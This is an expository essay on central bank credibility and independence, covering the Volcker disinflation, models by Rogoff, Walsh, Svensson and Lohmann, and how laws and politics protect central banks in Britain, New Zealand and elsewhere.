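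McCallum was commenting on *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?* (1996) by Mervyn King, then the Bank of England's chief economist, who reached the same conclusion for a different reason. King assumes that the bank isn't trying to push unemployment below its natural rate, which amounts to setting b at zero in the inflation game. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and the Federal Reserve's vice-chairman in the mid-1990s, also thought from his time there that officials didn't try to surprise people with inflation to do this. Siklos quotes his definition of credibility: people believe you "even though you are bound by no rule" and may have a reason to go back on your word. On this view, a bank earns belief by matching its deeds to its words over time.

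Blinder also surveyed the heads of 84 central banks, who ranked a record of honesty first among the ways to build credibility, closely followed by independence. They gave little weight to devices that academic economists had proposed, such as tying officials' pay to results. Central bankers have an interest in thinking that honesty and independence matter most, but private-sector economists gave very similar answers in a later survey, *Credibility and Transparency of Central Banks*. Ehrmann (2024) reports a survey of euro-area central banks in which more than 70 per cent of respondents called credibility and trust an "extremely important" aim of their communication with the public. These surveys record expert opinion, which is weaker evidence than what happens when a central bank tries to earn credibility.

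### The Volcker disinflation

American inflation averaged 2.3 per cent in the 1960s and 7.1 per cent in the 1970s, on King's figures. Medley recounts in *Volcker's Announcement of Anti-Inflation Measures* that Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979 and announced new measures against inflation that October. Inflation still reached nearly 15 per cent in early 1980. The Federal Reserve let interest rates rise to around 20 per cent, and the economy went into a deep recession in 1981.

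Federal Reserve History's *Recession of 1981-82* reports that unemployment rose from 7.4 per cent when the recession began to nearly 11 per cent at the end of 1982. Members of Congress repeatedly asked Volcker to loosen monetary policy. He replied that giving up before people expected lower inflation would do more harm for longer. Inflation was down to 5 per cent by October 1982 and fell below 3 per cent in 1983. Unemployment had fallen to 8 per cent a year after its peak.

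Goodfriend and King (2005), in *The Incredible Volcker Disinflation*, think most of the output lost during the disinflation was lost because people did not believe Volcker. Many economists concluded instead that his credibility had kept the loss small, since it was far less than earlier estimates by the economist Arthur Okun had implied. Those estimates implied output 9 to 27 per cent below capacity and a total loss of 36 to 108 per cent of a year's output.

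Goodfriend and King's main evidence is long-term interest rates. Lenders charge for the inflation they expect, so these rates show whether lenders think low inflation will last. The rates stayed high and erratic well after Volcker began fighting inflation. When Goodfriend and King read transcripts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, they were surprised to find that Volcker and his colleagues had been watching the same rates for the same reason.

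On this account, Volcker was keeping a promise that people did not yet believe. In Barro and Gordon's model, people forgive a broken promise after one year in which inflation turns out as they expected. American lenders took much longer, which fits better with a public trying to work out what kind of official it has. King adds that the longer inflation has been high, the longer people will probably take to believe policy has changed.

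It is hard to say how much of the unemployment came from disbelief. McCallum points out that economists don't agree even on the basic mechanism that links monetary policy to output in the short run. In King's model, a disinflation that everyone believes doesn't reduce output, and in a model by Laurence Ball, it can even raise output if it is fast. So the same recession could imply a lot of disbelief in one model and less in another.

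The episode supports McCallum on one point. The Federal Reserve brought inflation down without a new law forcing it to, despite great economic harm and pressure from Congress. But the same institution had held interest rates far too low for most of the 1970s. McCallum compares its decisions with a formula by the economist John Taylor, which gives a higher interest rate when inflation or output is too high. From 1974 to late 1980, the formula's rate was always at least 3 percentage points above the actual one, and for a while in early 1980 the gap was more than 10 points.

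McCallum's explanation is that some important central banks had not yet accepted that inflation depended on monetary policy. If so, their officials were mistaken rather than tempted, and later officials could learn from the mistake. But his argument gives the public no way to know whether the next official will have learned from it, or will care as much as Volcker did. Concern for reputation will stop officials from surprising the public only under the conditions that reputation needs, and officials who hold back out of good sense or character may have successors who lack those qualities.

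In Stokey's model of this problem, power passes at random between a far-sighted government and a short-sighted one. People set their wages without knowing which they will have, so the far-sighted government has to adjust its policy to compensate for their fear of the short-sighted one. If a short-sighted government is likely enough, a simple rule is better for both the public and the far-sighted government, because it restrains the short-sighted government a great deal and the far-sighted one only a little.

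## Why hand monetary policy to an independent central bank?

A simple rule can leave even a good government unable to respond to unforeseen events. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a 1986 economics conference paper, Rogoff gives the example of oil shocks. People writing a monetary rule into a constitution in 1960 would have known much less than their successors about how to respond to one.

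Another option is to delegate the decision to an agent whose aims, incentives or tenure differ from the delegator's. The agent can use judgement when something unexpected happens, but its different position may protect it from the temptation to inflate. Kydland and Prescott's argument doesn't lead directly to this remedy. Debelle and Fischer point out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* that it was an argument for rules, which a technical office could carry out without any independence. The case for an independent bank rests on the need for judgement.

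### A model with shocks

The inflation game had no shocks in it, so it can't show what judgement is worth. A slightly different loss can:

loss = χπ² + (π − πᵉ + ε − k)²

As before, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The new term ε is a shock to output, such as a jump in the price of oil, and shocks average zero over time. Output differs from its natural level by π − πᵉ + ε per cent, so each point of surprise inflation adds 1 per cent to output. The government wants output to be k per cent above its natural level, which tempts it to create surprise inflation. The number χ measures how much it dislikes inflation compared with missing its output goal.

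People set wages first. Then the shock arrives, and the policymaker sees it and chooses π. More inflation stops helping when χπ + (π − πᵉ + ε − k) = 0, so the policymaker chooses

π = (πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + χ)

People can work this out, but they don't know the shock in advance, so they expect the average. Setting ε to zero and π equal to πᵉ gives πᵉ = k/χ. Putting that back into the formula gives

π = k/χ − ε/(1 + χ)

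and output differs from its natural level by χε/(1 + χ).

The inflation bias is k/χ. The rest of the formula is the policymaker's response to the shock, which is useful. With k = 2 and χ = 0.5, inflation averages 4 per cent. If an oil shock would otherwise take 3 per cent off output, the policymaker lets inflation rise to 6 per cent, and output falls by only 1 per cent. Output bears a third of the shock, χ/(1 + χ), and higher inflation absorbs the rest. The best possible rule has the same response without the bias, so inflation would average zero and rise to 2 per cent after this shock.

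### Appointing someone who dislikes inflation more

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. Economists call this person a conservative central banker, regardless of party politics. If the weight on inflation, χ, is 0.5 for the public and 1 for the banker, the inflation bias falls from 4 per cent to 2. But the share of each shock that stays in output rises from a third to a half, so recessions are deeper.

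To compare the gain with the cost, suppose shocks have a variance of 9, so a typical one is about 3 per cent of output. The table gives the average yearly loss to a public whose own χ is 0.5. It leaves out a loss of 4 that is the same in every row because no banker can keep output 2 per cent above its natural level on average.

| Banker's χ | Average inflation | Share of shocks left in output | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total |
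|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as the public) | 4% | 1/3 | 8.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |
| 1 | 2% | 1/2 | 2.00 | 3.38 | 5.38 |
| 1.5 | 1.3% | 3/5 | 0.89 | 3.96 | 4.85 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0% | All | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

The best banker here has a χ of about 1.5. Rogoff proved the general result that the ideal weight on inflation is larger than the public's but not infinite. A banker who shares the public's aims already responds to shocks in the best way, so making that banker slightly stricter cuts the bias noticeably and does almost no harm. Making an already strict banker stricter removes little more bias and does real damage in recessions. The best banker is less strict when shocks are bigger, so if a typical shock were 4 per cent of output, the best χ would be about 1.2.

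The economist Robert Hall, commenting on Debelle and Fischer's paper, compared central bankers to judges. A sentence can't prevent a crime that has already happened, so a judge who looks only at the case in hand will be too lenient. Society could fix sentences by law, which corresponds to a monetary rule, or appoint tough judges, which corresponds to Rogoff's proposal. Hall objected that tough judges might also convict innocent people, just as tough bankers don't care about recessions.

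Rogoff's design needs nobody to punish the banker, because the banker acts on his or her own preferences. The legislature only has to leave the banker alone, though it will often wish it hadn't promised to. In the example, when people expect 2 per cent inflation, the government would prefer 2.67 per cent. Rogoff expects Congress to complain about high interest rates but still reappoint the banker, because doing so keeps expected inflation low for the next round of wage bargaining.

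The public also has to know whether the banker is strict. Canzoneri objected that it can never be sure. Rogoff replied that people can learn something from a candidate's career, past statements and choice of friends, as voters do with politicians. It is enough if some candidates are more likely than others to be strict. But an ambitious candidate who isn't strict has a reason to sound strict until the appointment is secure, much as Backus and Driffill's wet policymaker imitates a hard-nosed one.

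### Charging the banker for inflation

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, found a way to remove the bias without deepening recessions. The government appoints someone who shares the public's aims and adds a penalty of 2k for each point of inflation, so the banker's loss becomes

χπ² + (π − πᵉ + ε − k)² + 2kπ

The banker now chooses π = (πᵉ − ε)/(1 + χ). Because k no longer appears, people expect zero inflation, and the response to shocks is the same as under the best rule. In the example, the penalty is 4 per point, and the public's total loss falls to 3, compared with 4.85 under the best of Rogoff's bankers.

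A constant penalty per point of inflation works because the temptation to inflate is also constant. Wanting 2 per cent more output than the economy can sustain adds 4 to what the banker gains from each point of inflation, in both slumps and booms. The charge of 4 cancels this gain and changes nothing else. When inflation is below zero, the banker earns a bonus at the same rate.

Walsh (1995), however, stresses in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* that a contract penalising inflation alone gives the best result only if the banker weighs inflation against unemployment as society does. If the banker does not want extra output, as King assumed of central banks, k is zero and a penalty of 4 per point of inflation produces 4 per cent deflation.

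Someone also has to enforce the penalty. Walsh shows that a dismissal rule, under which the government fires the banker if inflation passes a critical level, can have the same effect as cutting the banker's salary. By then the government may be privately pleased with the inflation, since it has just enjoyed a boom. Walsh argues that it will fire the banker anyway, because it can easily find a new one and wants people to expect low inflation next time.

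New Zealand came closest to this design. Under a 1989 law, the governor of its central bank and the finance minister agreed on a published target, at first 0 to 2 per cent inflation, with exceptions for events such as natural disasters and livestock disease. The governor could lose the job for missing it. By 1995 the bank was forecasting that consumer prices would rise by more than 3 per cent, but that "underlying" inflation, which the bank estimated itself, would peak at 1.9 per cent. Walsh took this as a sign that a central bank might evade even a carefully written contract. A penalty for missing a target is weaker if the person who faces it can influence how inflation is measured.

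### A target set deliberately low

Many central banks have an inflation target instead of a penalty. If the target is π* and the bank dislikes inflation above or below it, the first term of the loss becomes χ(π − π*)². People then expect inflation of π* + k/χ. With a target of zero, inflation still averages 4 per cent, because the bank overshoots the target by the full old bias.

Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that the government can offset the overshooting by setting the target below the inflation rate it wants. With a target of −4 per cent, inflation in the example averages zero. The term χ(π + 4)² expands to χπ² + 8χπ + 16χ, and when χ = 0.5 the middle term is 4π, exactly Walsh's penalty. The bank therefore responds to shocks as it would under the contract, which makes this design better than Rogoff's.

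The drawback is that the bank misses its target almost every year. Svensson accepts that such targets may not be fully credible but thinks they are much easier to introduce than contracts. If a government instead announces the inflation rate it really wants, it will get that rate on average only if its bank does not want extra output. On this model, a realistic target of 2 per cent works either because k is close to zero, as King thought, or because something else restrains the bank.

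Setting the right low target also requires knowing the banker's preferences. If the banker's χ turns out to be 1, a target of −4 per cent produces average inflation of −2 per cent, while Walsh's penalty still produces zero, because 2k doesn't depend on χ. Beetsma and Jensen find in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences* that when the banker's preferences are uncertain, the best penalty does better than the best target, and a combination of the two does best.

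Inflation targets and contract penalties can both fall short when the temptation to inflate changes from year to year. If unemployment lingers after a slump, the inflation bias rises and falls with it, and a constant target or penalty removes only the average bias. Svensson finds that one remedy is to give a target that varies with the state of the economy to a banker who is also conservative in Rogoff's sense. In *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, Herrendorf and Lockwood find that if unions learn something about a shock before they sign their wage agreements, a conservative banker can be worth appointing even when the government can also use contracts and targets.

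### An override that costs something

Rogoff's banker does the most harm when shocks are large. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government override the banker at some loss to itself. Debelle and Fischer report that in her model the government never uses the override, because the threat alone is enough to change what the banker does.

Suppose again that the banker's χ is 1, the government's is 0.5, and people expect 2 per cent inflation. Overruling the banker adds 1.5 units to the government's loss, perhaps through public embarrassment.

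| Shock to output | Inflation the banker would choose alone | Inflation the government wants | Government's gain from overruling | Inflation the banker delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.67% | 0.67 | 2% |
| −4% | 4% | 5.33% | 2.67 | 4.33% |
| −10% | 7% | 9.33% | 8.17 | 8.33% |

In an ordinary year, the government would gain less than 1.5 by overruling the banker, so the banker is free to act. After a shock of −10 per cent, it would gain much more than 1.5. The banker therefore raises inflation to 8.33 per cent, where the government would gain exactly 1.5 by stepping in and so has no reason to. The banker prefers this to the 9.33 per cent the government would impose. Output falls by 3.67 per cent instead of 5.

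The penalty for overruling the banker has to be neither too small nor too large. With no penalty, the government would overrule the banker every year, and people would go back to expecting 4 per cent inflation. If the penalty were so large that the government would never accept it, the banker would never have to give way. Even with a sensible penalty, people will expect slightly more than 2 per cent, because they allow for the years in which the banker gives way.

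The government enforces this design against the banker, but the penalty for overruling the bank also has to restrain the government, so it can't be a fee that ministers pay to themselves. Walsh suggests requiring the government to give any instructions to the bank in public, so that voters, unions and lenders can see who chose the extra inflation. The restraint is only as strong as their reaction. In a crisis that most voters blame on the bank, overruling it might not hurt the government politically, and might even be popular.

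### Who chooses the goal?

Debelle and Fischer distinguish two kinds of central bank independence. A bank has goal independence if it is free to choose the aim of policy, and instrument independence if it is free to choose the means of reaching a set aim. In the early 1990s New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because it chose its target jointly with the government and then decided for itself how to hit it. The Federal Reserve had instrument independence and, because its legal mandate was vague, a good deal of goal independence too. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither.

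Debelle and Fischer recommend that a central bank have instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to pursue its goal, but not goal independence, the freedom to choose the goal. The remedies of Rogoff, Walsh and Svensson all assume that the government knows what it wants the bank to do, and none of them is a reason to let the bank choose its own goal. In Rogoff's design, the government sets the goal indirectly by appointing a central banker who already holds it.

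A bank that chose its own goal would probably become too strict. Walsh explains this using Rogoff's argument that the public gains by appointing a banker stricter than itself. That banker also faces a bias, and would gain in the same way by handing over to someone stricter still. In the example, a banker with a χ of 1.5 would prefer a successor with a χ of about 3, who would prefer one with a χ above 5. Letting bankers choose how their performance is measured has the same effect. In Walsh's model, it leads to a bank that gives no weight to unemployment, however much the public cares about it. Walsh suggests that this may be why central bankers increasingly asked for mandates that mentioned only inflation.

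A central bank that controls its own instruments must also be free to refuse the government money. If ministers can set taxes and spending and then make the bank print money to cover the gap, they in effect choose the inflation rate, whatever the law says about interest rates. In Debelle and Fischer's model, this arrangement leaves the public worse off if the bank dislikes inflation more than the ministers do. But a bank that never allows any inflation also does harm in the model, because the government loses the revenue from creating money and raises taxes, which reduces output.

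Debelle and Fischer also compared 17 industrialised countries. Inflation was most closely related to whether the law required the central bank to keep prices stable and whether the bank controlled its own policy instruments. Rules about who appointed its officials and how long they served had no significant relationship with inflation. These results are only suggestive because the sample is small, and a public that hates inflation may produce both low inflation and strict laws.

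Two decades later, Debelle still defended the distinction in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*. Elected politicians set aims for many public bodies and leave officials to pursue them, so on this view central banks are not unusual, as long as they answer to the political process for achieving the aims it gives them.

### Long terms and protection from dismissal

Governments can also change how long central bankers serve. Rogoff suggests long terms for central bank governors because reputation restrains officials more when they expect to stay. Staggered terms can extend the bank's horizon further, because some officials always have years left to serve. They also stop a new government from replacing the whole board at once.

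Secure tenure may be worthwhile even where nobody is tempted to inflate. *Dynamic Incentives and the Optimal Delegation of Political Power* (Eggertsson and Le Borgne, 2005) compares an elected politician with an appointed technocrat who can't be dismissed. Everyone in the model wants the same things. The officeholder forecasts a shock and chooses a policy in each of two periods, and effort in the first period improves the forecasts in the second. The politician may lose an election and never benefit from what he has learned, so he has less reason to make the effort. Alexander Hamilton argued similarly in 1788 that people care more about a post they hold securely.

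The politician may also ignore what he knows. Suppose his own forecast leads him to think the public is wrong. If he goes against public opinion and turns out to be mistaken, voters will conclude that he is incompetent, whereas if he follows it and the policy fails, he keeps his job because everyone made the same mistake. A technocrat doesn't face election, so he can act on the better forecast.

The drawback of secure tenure is that the public can't remove a technocrat who turns out to be incompetent. A full term for a US Federal Reserve governor lasts 14 years. Eggertsson and Le Borgne find that delegation becomes more attractive as the task becomes more complex, and less attractive as candidates' ability becomes harder to judge beforehand. They also assume that everyone agrees on the goal. Where people's preferences differ or change, an official protected from public opinion can ignore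 it even when it is right.

Protection from dismissal also conflicts with Walsh's contract, which relies on the threat of dismissal. Walsh criticised the plans for the European Central Bank on these grounds, because its board members would serve a single eight-year term, which protects them from politicians but removes one way of holding them to their task. A law can try to protect officials and still hold them to their task by letting the government remove them for missing a published target, but not for refusing a minister's request. This works only if someone other than the minister can tell which of the two has happened, and the government leaves its own law in place.

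## What stops a government from taking the power back?

Walsh's contract binds a central banker only while the government enforces it, and the government wanted surprise inflation in the first place. The second fallacy in Bennett McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* is the belief that such a contract solves the problem. If nothing can hold a policymaker to its promises, he argued, nothing can hold the government and its central bank, taken together, to theirs. The contract only moves the temptation to inflate from the bank to the government.

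Putting the arrangement into law doesn't guarantee that it will last, because governments can ignore or replace laws. Bilbiie notes in *Deus ex machina* (2006) that McCallum's main example was the gold standard in the United States, which the country had long since abandoned in practice but not in law. New Zealand also changed its agreement with its central bank more than once.

### The price of repeal

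In the inflation game, a policymaker gains 8 by setting inflation at 4 per cent when people expect zero. Suppose the government has handed the decision to a central bank that always delivers zero. The government can still repeal the bank's independence and set inflation itself, but repeal brings a political loss, c, measured in the same units as the gain.

If c is less than 8, the government repeals the law. People foresee this and expect 4 per cent inflation, but delivering it is still 8 better for the government than delivering zero. Its loss is then 8 plus c, so it would have done better never to delegate. If c is 8 or more, repeal isn't worthwhile. People foresee that too, so they expect zero inflation, and the loss is zero.

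Breaking a plain promise also has a political cost. If that cost were 8 or more, the government could keep its word without the bank. Delegation works if breaking a promise costs 3 and repealing the law costs 10, but it makes no difference if both cost 3 or both cost 10. McCallum's argument therefore depends on whether repealing a central bank's independence costs more than going back on a policy, and if so, why.

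The temptation to repeal also varies with b, the benefit of surprise inflation. With a = 1, the gain from repeal is b²/2. A bank that wants to survive can give the government part of what it wants, as Lohmann's banker does under the threat of an override. It has to raise inflation until repeal would gain the government no more than c.

| Benefit of surprise, b | Gain from repeal if the bank delivers 0% | Inflation the bank must allow if c = 5 | Inflation the bank must allow if c = 10 |
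|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (calm) | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 (usual) | 8 | 0.84% | 0% |
| 6 (war or oil shock) | 18 | 2.84% | 1.53% |

A cost of 10 protects the bank completely in a usual year but not in a war. In the last row, the government never repeals the law, so the bank keeps its legal independence, but it still gives in to the government. A central bank law that has stood unchanged for decades is therefore only weak evidence that the bank has been free.

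Reducing what a government would gain from repeal helps protect a central bank's independence, as does increasing what it would lose. Wood (2006) compares the British laws of 1833 and 1998 on the Bank of England and argues that a central bank can be independent of the government only if the government is independent of the central bank. From the Bank's founding in 1694 until 1815, England was constantly at war or preparing for war. A government that needs its central bank's money to pay an army has far more to gain from taking control than one that can borrow elsewhere.

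### Watering down the contract

Governments can also weaken a contract a little at a time. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, asked what happens if changing the banker's terms is costly, with larger changes costing more. Economists call these reappointment costs, though they cover any change to the arrangement. Rotondi (2000) restates Jensen's model in a paper with the same title. Each year in the model, the government announces a penalty for inflation, people set wages, the government decides what penalty it will really impose, and then the bank chooses inflation.

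Without shocks, Walsh's penalty of 4 per point of inflation removes the example's inflation bias of 4 per cent. Suppose that changing the penalty costs the government half the square of the change, so a change of one unit costs 0.5 and a change of two costs 2. If the government announces a penalty of 4, it will cut it to 3 once people have set wages. People expect the cut, and inflation is 1 per cent.

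The government can do better by exaggerating. Its best choice is to announce a penalty of 4.8 and impose 3.6, which gives inflation of 0.4 per cent. If q is the cost of a one-unit change, inflation in this example is

4/(1 + 18q)

Inflation falls as q rises but reaches zero only if q is infinite. Still, cutting it from 4 per cent to 0.4 achieves most of what anyone wanted from an independent bank. The loss from failing to commit falls from 8 to 0.8, and nearly all of the remaining 0.8 is the cost of announcing one penalty and imposing another.

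Jensen's more surprising result is that a central bank can make reputation less effective at holding a government to its promise. Suppose the game repeats every year, and people respond to a breach with one year of distrust. Without a central bank, the government in this example gains 2.67 by breaking a promise of zero inflation and loses 8 from the distrust, so it keeps the promise if its discount factor δ is at least 0.33. (The gain is smaller than in the inflation game because each extra unit of output is worth less than the one before.) With a bank and q = 0.5, the gain falls to 0.67, but the loss falls to 0.8, so δ must be at least 0.83. The bank reduces the loss proportionally more than the gain because distrust now leads to inflation of only 0.4 per cent.

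Jensen concluded that economists had overemphasized delegation. He recommended studying how time inconsistency relates to structural policies, which could include measures against the economic flaws that make surprise inflation tempting.

Driffill and Rotondi get around his result in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*. The government announces a higher penalty than it needs, then imposes the one that produces zero inflation. Its loss rises with the square of the gap between the announced and imposed penalties, so a government that already imposes less than it announced would lose a lot by cutting the penalty further. They prove that the best announcement makes zero inflation easier to sustain than it would be without a bank. In the example, the government announces a penalty of 5.2 and imposes 4, and zero inflation holds for any δ above about 0.08.

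But the government then loses 0.72 every year because of the gap between the two penalties, almost as much as the 0.8 it would lose if people didn't trust it. A more patient government needs only a smaller gap. It is also a lot to expect the public to trust a government because it regularly imposes less than it announced.

### Would a government choose a good contract at all?

Bilbiie argues that a government wouldn't choose a good contract in the first place, whereas McCallum and Jensen worried that it wouldn't enforce one. Suppose people expect 4 per cent inflation. With no penalty, the bank delivers 4 per cent. With a penalty of 4 per point of inflation, it delivers only 2.67 per cent, unemployment rises, and the public's loss goes up by 2.67. A government that takes people's expectations as given therefore sets the penalty at zero, and the bank does what the government would have done.

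Proposals for an ideal central bank contract assume that a government can commit itself when it designs the bank but not when it sets inflation. Bilbiie compares this assumption to a deus ex machina and asks why a government with that ability wouldn't use it to set inflation.

Reappointment costs don't preserve the ideal contract in his model. If the government dislikes departing from that contract, it still cuts the penalty part of the way to zero, unless its dislike is infinite. If it instead dislikes changing last year's contract, the outcome is worse, because each cut becomes the starting point for the next. The table shows a government assumed to start with the ideal penalty of 4 and to consider each year separately.

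| Years after the reform | Inflation if a one-unit change costs 0.5 | Inflation if a one-unit change costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 1.9% |

Bilbiie says that such costs "merely postpone" the problem. Postponing it for twenty years would still be valuable, and a one-off cost of repeal, like c in the earlier example, would prevent the first small cut as well as the last.

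Bilbiie also extends the argument to governments that don't want extra output, which King and Blinder thought was the normal case. If firms set prices partly on expected inflation, a central bank facing a jump in costs does best to promise that it will stay strict for a while afterwards. The promise holds prices down at once, so the bank can control inflation with a smaller slump. Once the jump in costs has passed, however, the bank has no reason to stay strict. A contract could give it one by charging the bank for inflation this year if output was below its natural level last year. But by then the government has no reason to impose the charge, so it sets it at zero.

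All of this depends on when people learn the terms. In Bilbiie's model, the government chooses the penalty as though people's expectations were already settled. If people could see the penalty before they set wages, and knew it would last as long as those wages did, the government would have every reason to choose a good one. The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini answered McCallum this way in 1997. As Rotondi quotes them, the institution needs to be hard for the government to change only while existing wage agreements and loans are running. By the time the government can change it easily, people have had a chance to revise those agreements and loans.

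### Slow procedures and partners who disagree

Repealing a law can be harder than breaking a promise, partly because it takes longer. A finance minister who controls interest rates can cut them in a morning. Abolishing an independent central bank may take a bill, a debate and votes in two chambers, which gives unions and lenders time to adjust. Kydland and Prescott's proposal for rules that take effect only after two years would also give them that time.

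In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) show how political institutions make the contract costly to change, a cost Jensen had simply assumed. Constitutional procedures can slow renegotiation, reduce what a government gains from it, or rule it out. Giordani and Spagnolo offer the European Central Bank, with its treaty mandate, as an example of credible delegation. The same people face different procedures when changing a policy and when changing an institution, which weakens McCallum's claim that whoever can't commit to a policy can't commit to an institution either.

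A veto player is a person or party who must agree before a law can be changed. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, reports that Peter Moser (1999) and Philip Keefer and David Stasavage (2003) found that delegation improves commitment when a government has veto players who want different things.

The larger party in a coalition might gain 8 from surprise inflation, while the smaller one, whose voters are mostly savers, would lose 5. If the larger party runs the finance ministry and the ministry sets interest rates, inflation may be under way before its partner can object. If the law protects an independent bank, the larger party needs its partner's votes to repeal that law, and has to offer concessions worth at least 5. It would still be willing to do so, because it would gain 8. If the smaller party stood to lose 9, the larger party would not be willing to offer enough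 to win its votes.

If both parties wanted inflation, they could easily agree to repeal the bank's independence, however many votes the constitution required. That could happen in a war or a deep slump, when a government also gains most from repeal. Veto players therefore protect the bank least when it most needs protection, unless some of them lose from inflation even then.

### Who would notice, and who would mind?

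Another part of the cost comes from people outside the government. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for what leaders lose when others see them break a commitment. Susanne Lohmann, who proposed the costly override, applied the idea to institutions in 2003. Ministers can disguise a broken promise about inflation by blaming oil prices or a bad forecast, but they can't easily abolish a central bank's independence without anyone noticing.

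Al-Nowaihi and Levine made a similar argument about Walsh's contract. The government and the banker may both gain from rewriting it, so it can't bind them by itself. But rewriting it can be very visible, so the public can react. Jensen objected that this assumes the changes will be public. Rotondi mentions a related worry, from the economists Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff, that a government could secretly compensate a banker for the penalty. A published law still makes cheating harder, because the government has to hide the payment as well as its motive.

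The banker may also have a reputation to protect. In Rotondi's version of Jensen's model, the bank announces a target of zero inflation and loses people's trust if it misses. The government weakens the contract's penalty for inflation only if it thinks the bank will then inflate. If the bank would rather keep its reputation, the government would bear the cost of changing the contract and get no surprise inflation, so it leaves the contract alone. Rotondi shows that reappointment costs then need to be only moderately high to deter the government. However, the government in this model can change the banker's terms but can't replace the banker with someone who has no reputation to lose. If it could, the bank's reputation would protect it only to the extent that dismissal rules kept the banker in office.

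The economist Adam Posen argued in 1995 that a central bank's legal independence isn't enough without a coalition in society that is committed to defending it. He thought the financial community was the critical group, and that monetary policy would therefore largely reflect what it wanted. Rotondi notes that Posen gave no formal analysis and that Alberto Alesina disputed his evidence. If Posen is right, central banks stay free of ministers' influence partly by depending on bankers and investors.

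Public support can also come from results. After the financial crisis, politicians attacked central banks but went no further. A Cato Institute article on central bank independence suggests that central banks' part in preventing a complete collapse of the financial system may have helped them, and describes their past success as a crucial protection against popular anger. This protection is weak when a bank has to cause a recession before it has any success to show, as the Federal Reserve did under Volcker.

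### Delegation when the costs are the same

Perino takes up McCallum's hardest case, in which protecting a policy costs the government the same as protecting an official. The government wants a firm to undertake a project and promises to pay on completion, but once the firm has finished, the government would rather not pay. To make its promise credible, it can write it into law, using either a procedure that costs little and is easy to reverse or one that is costly both to use and to undo. Suppose that raising 10 in taxes costs society 12. The government will then keep a promise to pay 10 only if undoing the law costs it at least 12.

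If everyone knows what the project is worth, McCallum is right, and appointing an official to decide the payment adds nothing. But suppose the project usually brings a benefit of 40, and occasionally only 5. A law too simple to distinguish the two cases pays 10 in both. An official who pays less when the benefit is 5 avoids some of the waste, and the firm, anticipating this, puts in less effort in that case. The firm can still count on its 10 when the benefit is 40.

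In Perino's model, delegation reduces the money wasted by the promise, so the government is willing to pay for a stronger law to protect it. This increases commitment even though delegation doesn't make commitment cheaper. Perino thinks the reasoning also applies to monetary policy, where a rule can't list every shock. The reasoning doesn't apply to a bank whose task could be written as a fixed rule, and it assumes that the official, unlike the government, isn't tempted to break the promise.

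### Who enforces the last safeguard?

Each of these protections needs someone able and willing to enforce it. The banker's contract needs a government that will impose the penalty. If the government is unwilling, a coalition partner may be able to stop it from changing the law, but the partner has to dislike inflation or fear voters who do. Hurwicz met the same regress when he asked who guards the guardians, and his chain of guards ended with the public.

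The public is poorly placed to guard against inflation, because in the inflation game the gain of 8 from a surprise goes to the same people who are supposed to punish it. If all voters were alike, they would welcome the surprise and regret only the distrust that followed. But voters differ, because inflation helps people with mortgages and hurts people with savings. Savers have a reason to defend the central bank, but they may be outnumbered by borrowers, who may not have one.

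Unions and lenders don't need a majority to punish a government that takes the power back. They do it by protecting themselves, so nobody has to guard them, and the regress of guards can end with them. This works only if the government needs something from them that they are free to refuse. A government that can order banks to buy its bonds at a fixed interest rate can abolish the central bank's independence without paying more to borrow from them.

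## How have laws, courts and politics protected central banks?

In the inflation game, an independent central bank survives if the government would lose more by repealing its independence than it would gain from surprise inflation. How much real governments would lose has varied widely. British governments could have ended the Bank of England's independence with one act of Parliament but have never tried. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors in under two years, and nobody in Turkey could stop him.

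| Central bank | Who could end its independence | What it would take | Powers short of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, since 1998 | Parliament | An ordinary act | The Treasury can give instructions for up to three months |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, under its 1989 Act | Parliament | An ordinary act | Ministers could set a different goal for up to a year |
| Bundesbank, 1957 to 1998 | The Bundestag | An ordinary act | Ministers could delay a decision by two weeks |
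| Federal Reserve | Congress | An ordinary act, which the president can veto | The president can remove a governor "for cause" |
| European Central Bank | The European Union's member states | A treaty change that every state ratifies | None |
| Central Bank of Turkey, after 2018 | In practice, the president | A decree | He could also dismiss the governor |

### Laws that a simple majority could repeal

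The Bank of England Act 1998 ended the Treasury's power to direct the Bank on monetary policy. The Treasury still defines price stability by setting an inflation target at least once a year, so the Bank has only instrument independence. Section 19 also lets the Treasury direct the Bank again in an emergency, if it has consulted the governor and is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Treasury's order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even with their approval.

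This is close to Susanne Lohmann's costly override. The cost here is having to defend the order in public. No government used the power in the 2008 financial crisis, or when inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. That may be because governments do not want to defend such an order, or because a government that sets the target each year rarely needs the power. Nobody has had to resist an attempt to override the Bank, so nobody knows how much political damage an attempt would do to a government.

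New Zealand's 1989 Act had a similar clause, which let ministers publish an order giving the bank a goal other than price stability for up to a year. Governments chose to change the bank's ordinary goals instead, which was easy in a parliament with one chamber. A new coalition widened the target range from 0–2 to 0–3 per cent after the 1996 election, and another government made it 1–3 per cent in 2002. Parliament added employment to the bank's goals in 2018, and a newly elected government removed it in 2023. The governors accepted these changes, and the bank went on setting interest rates itself.

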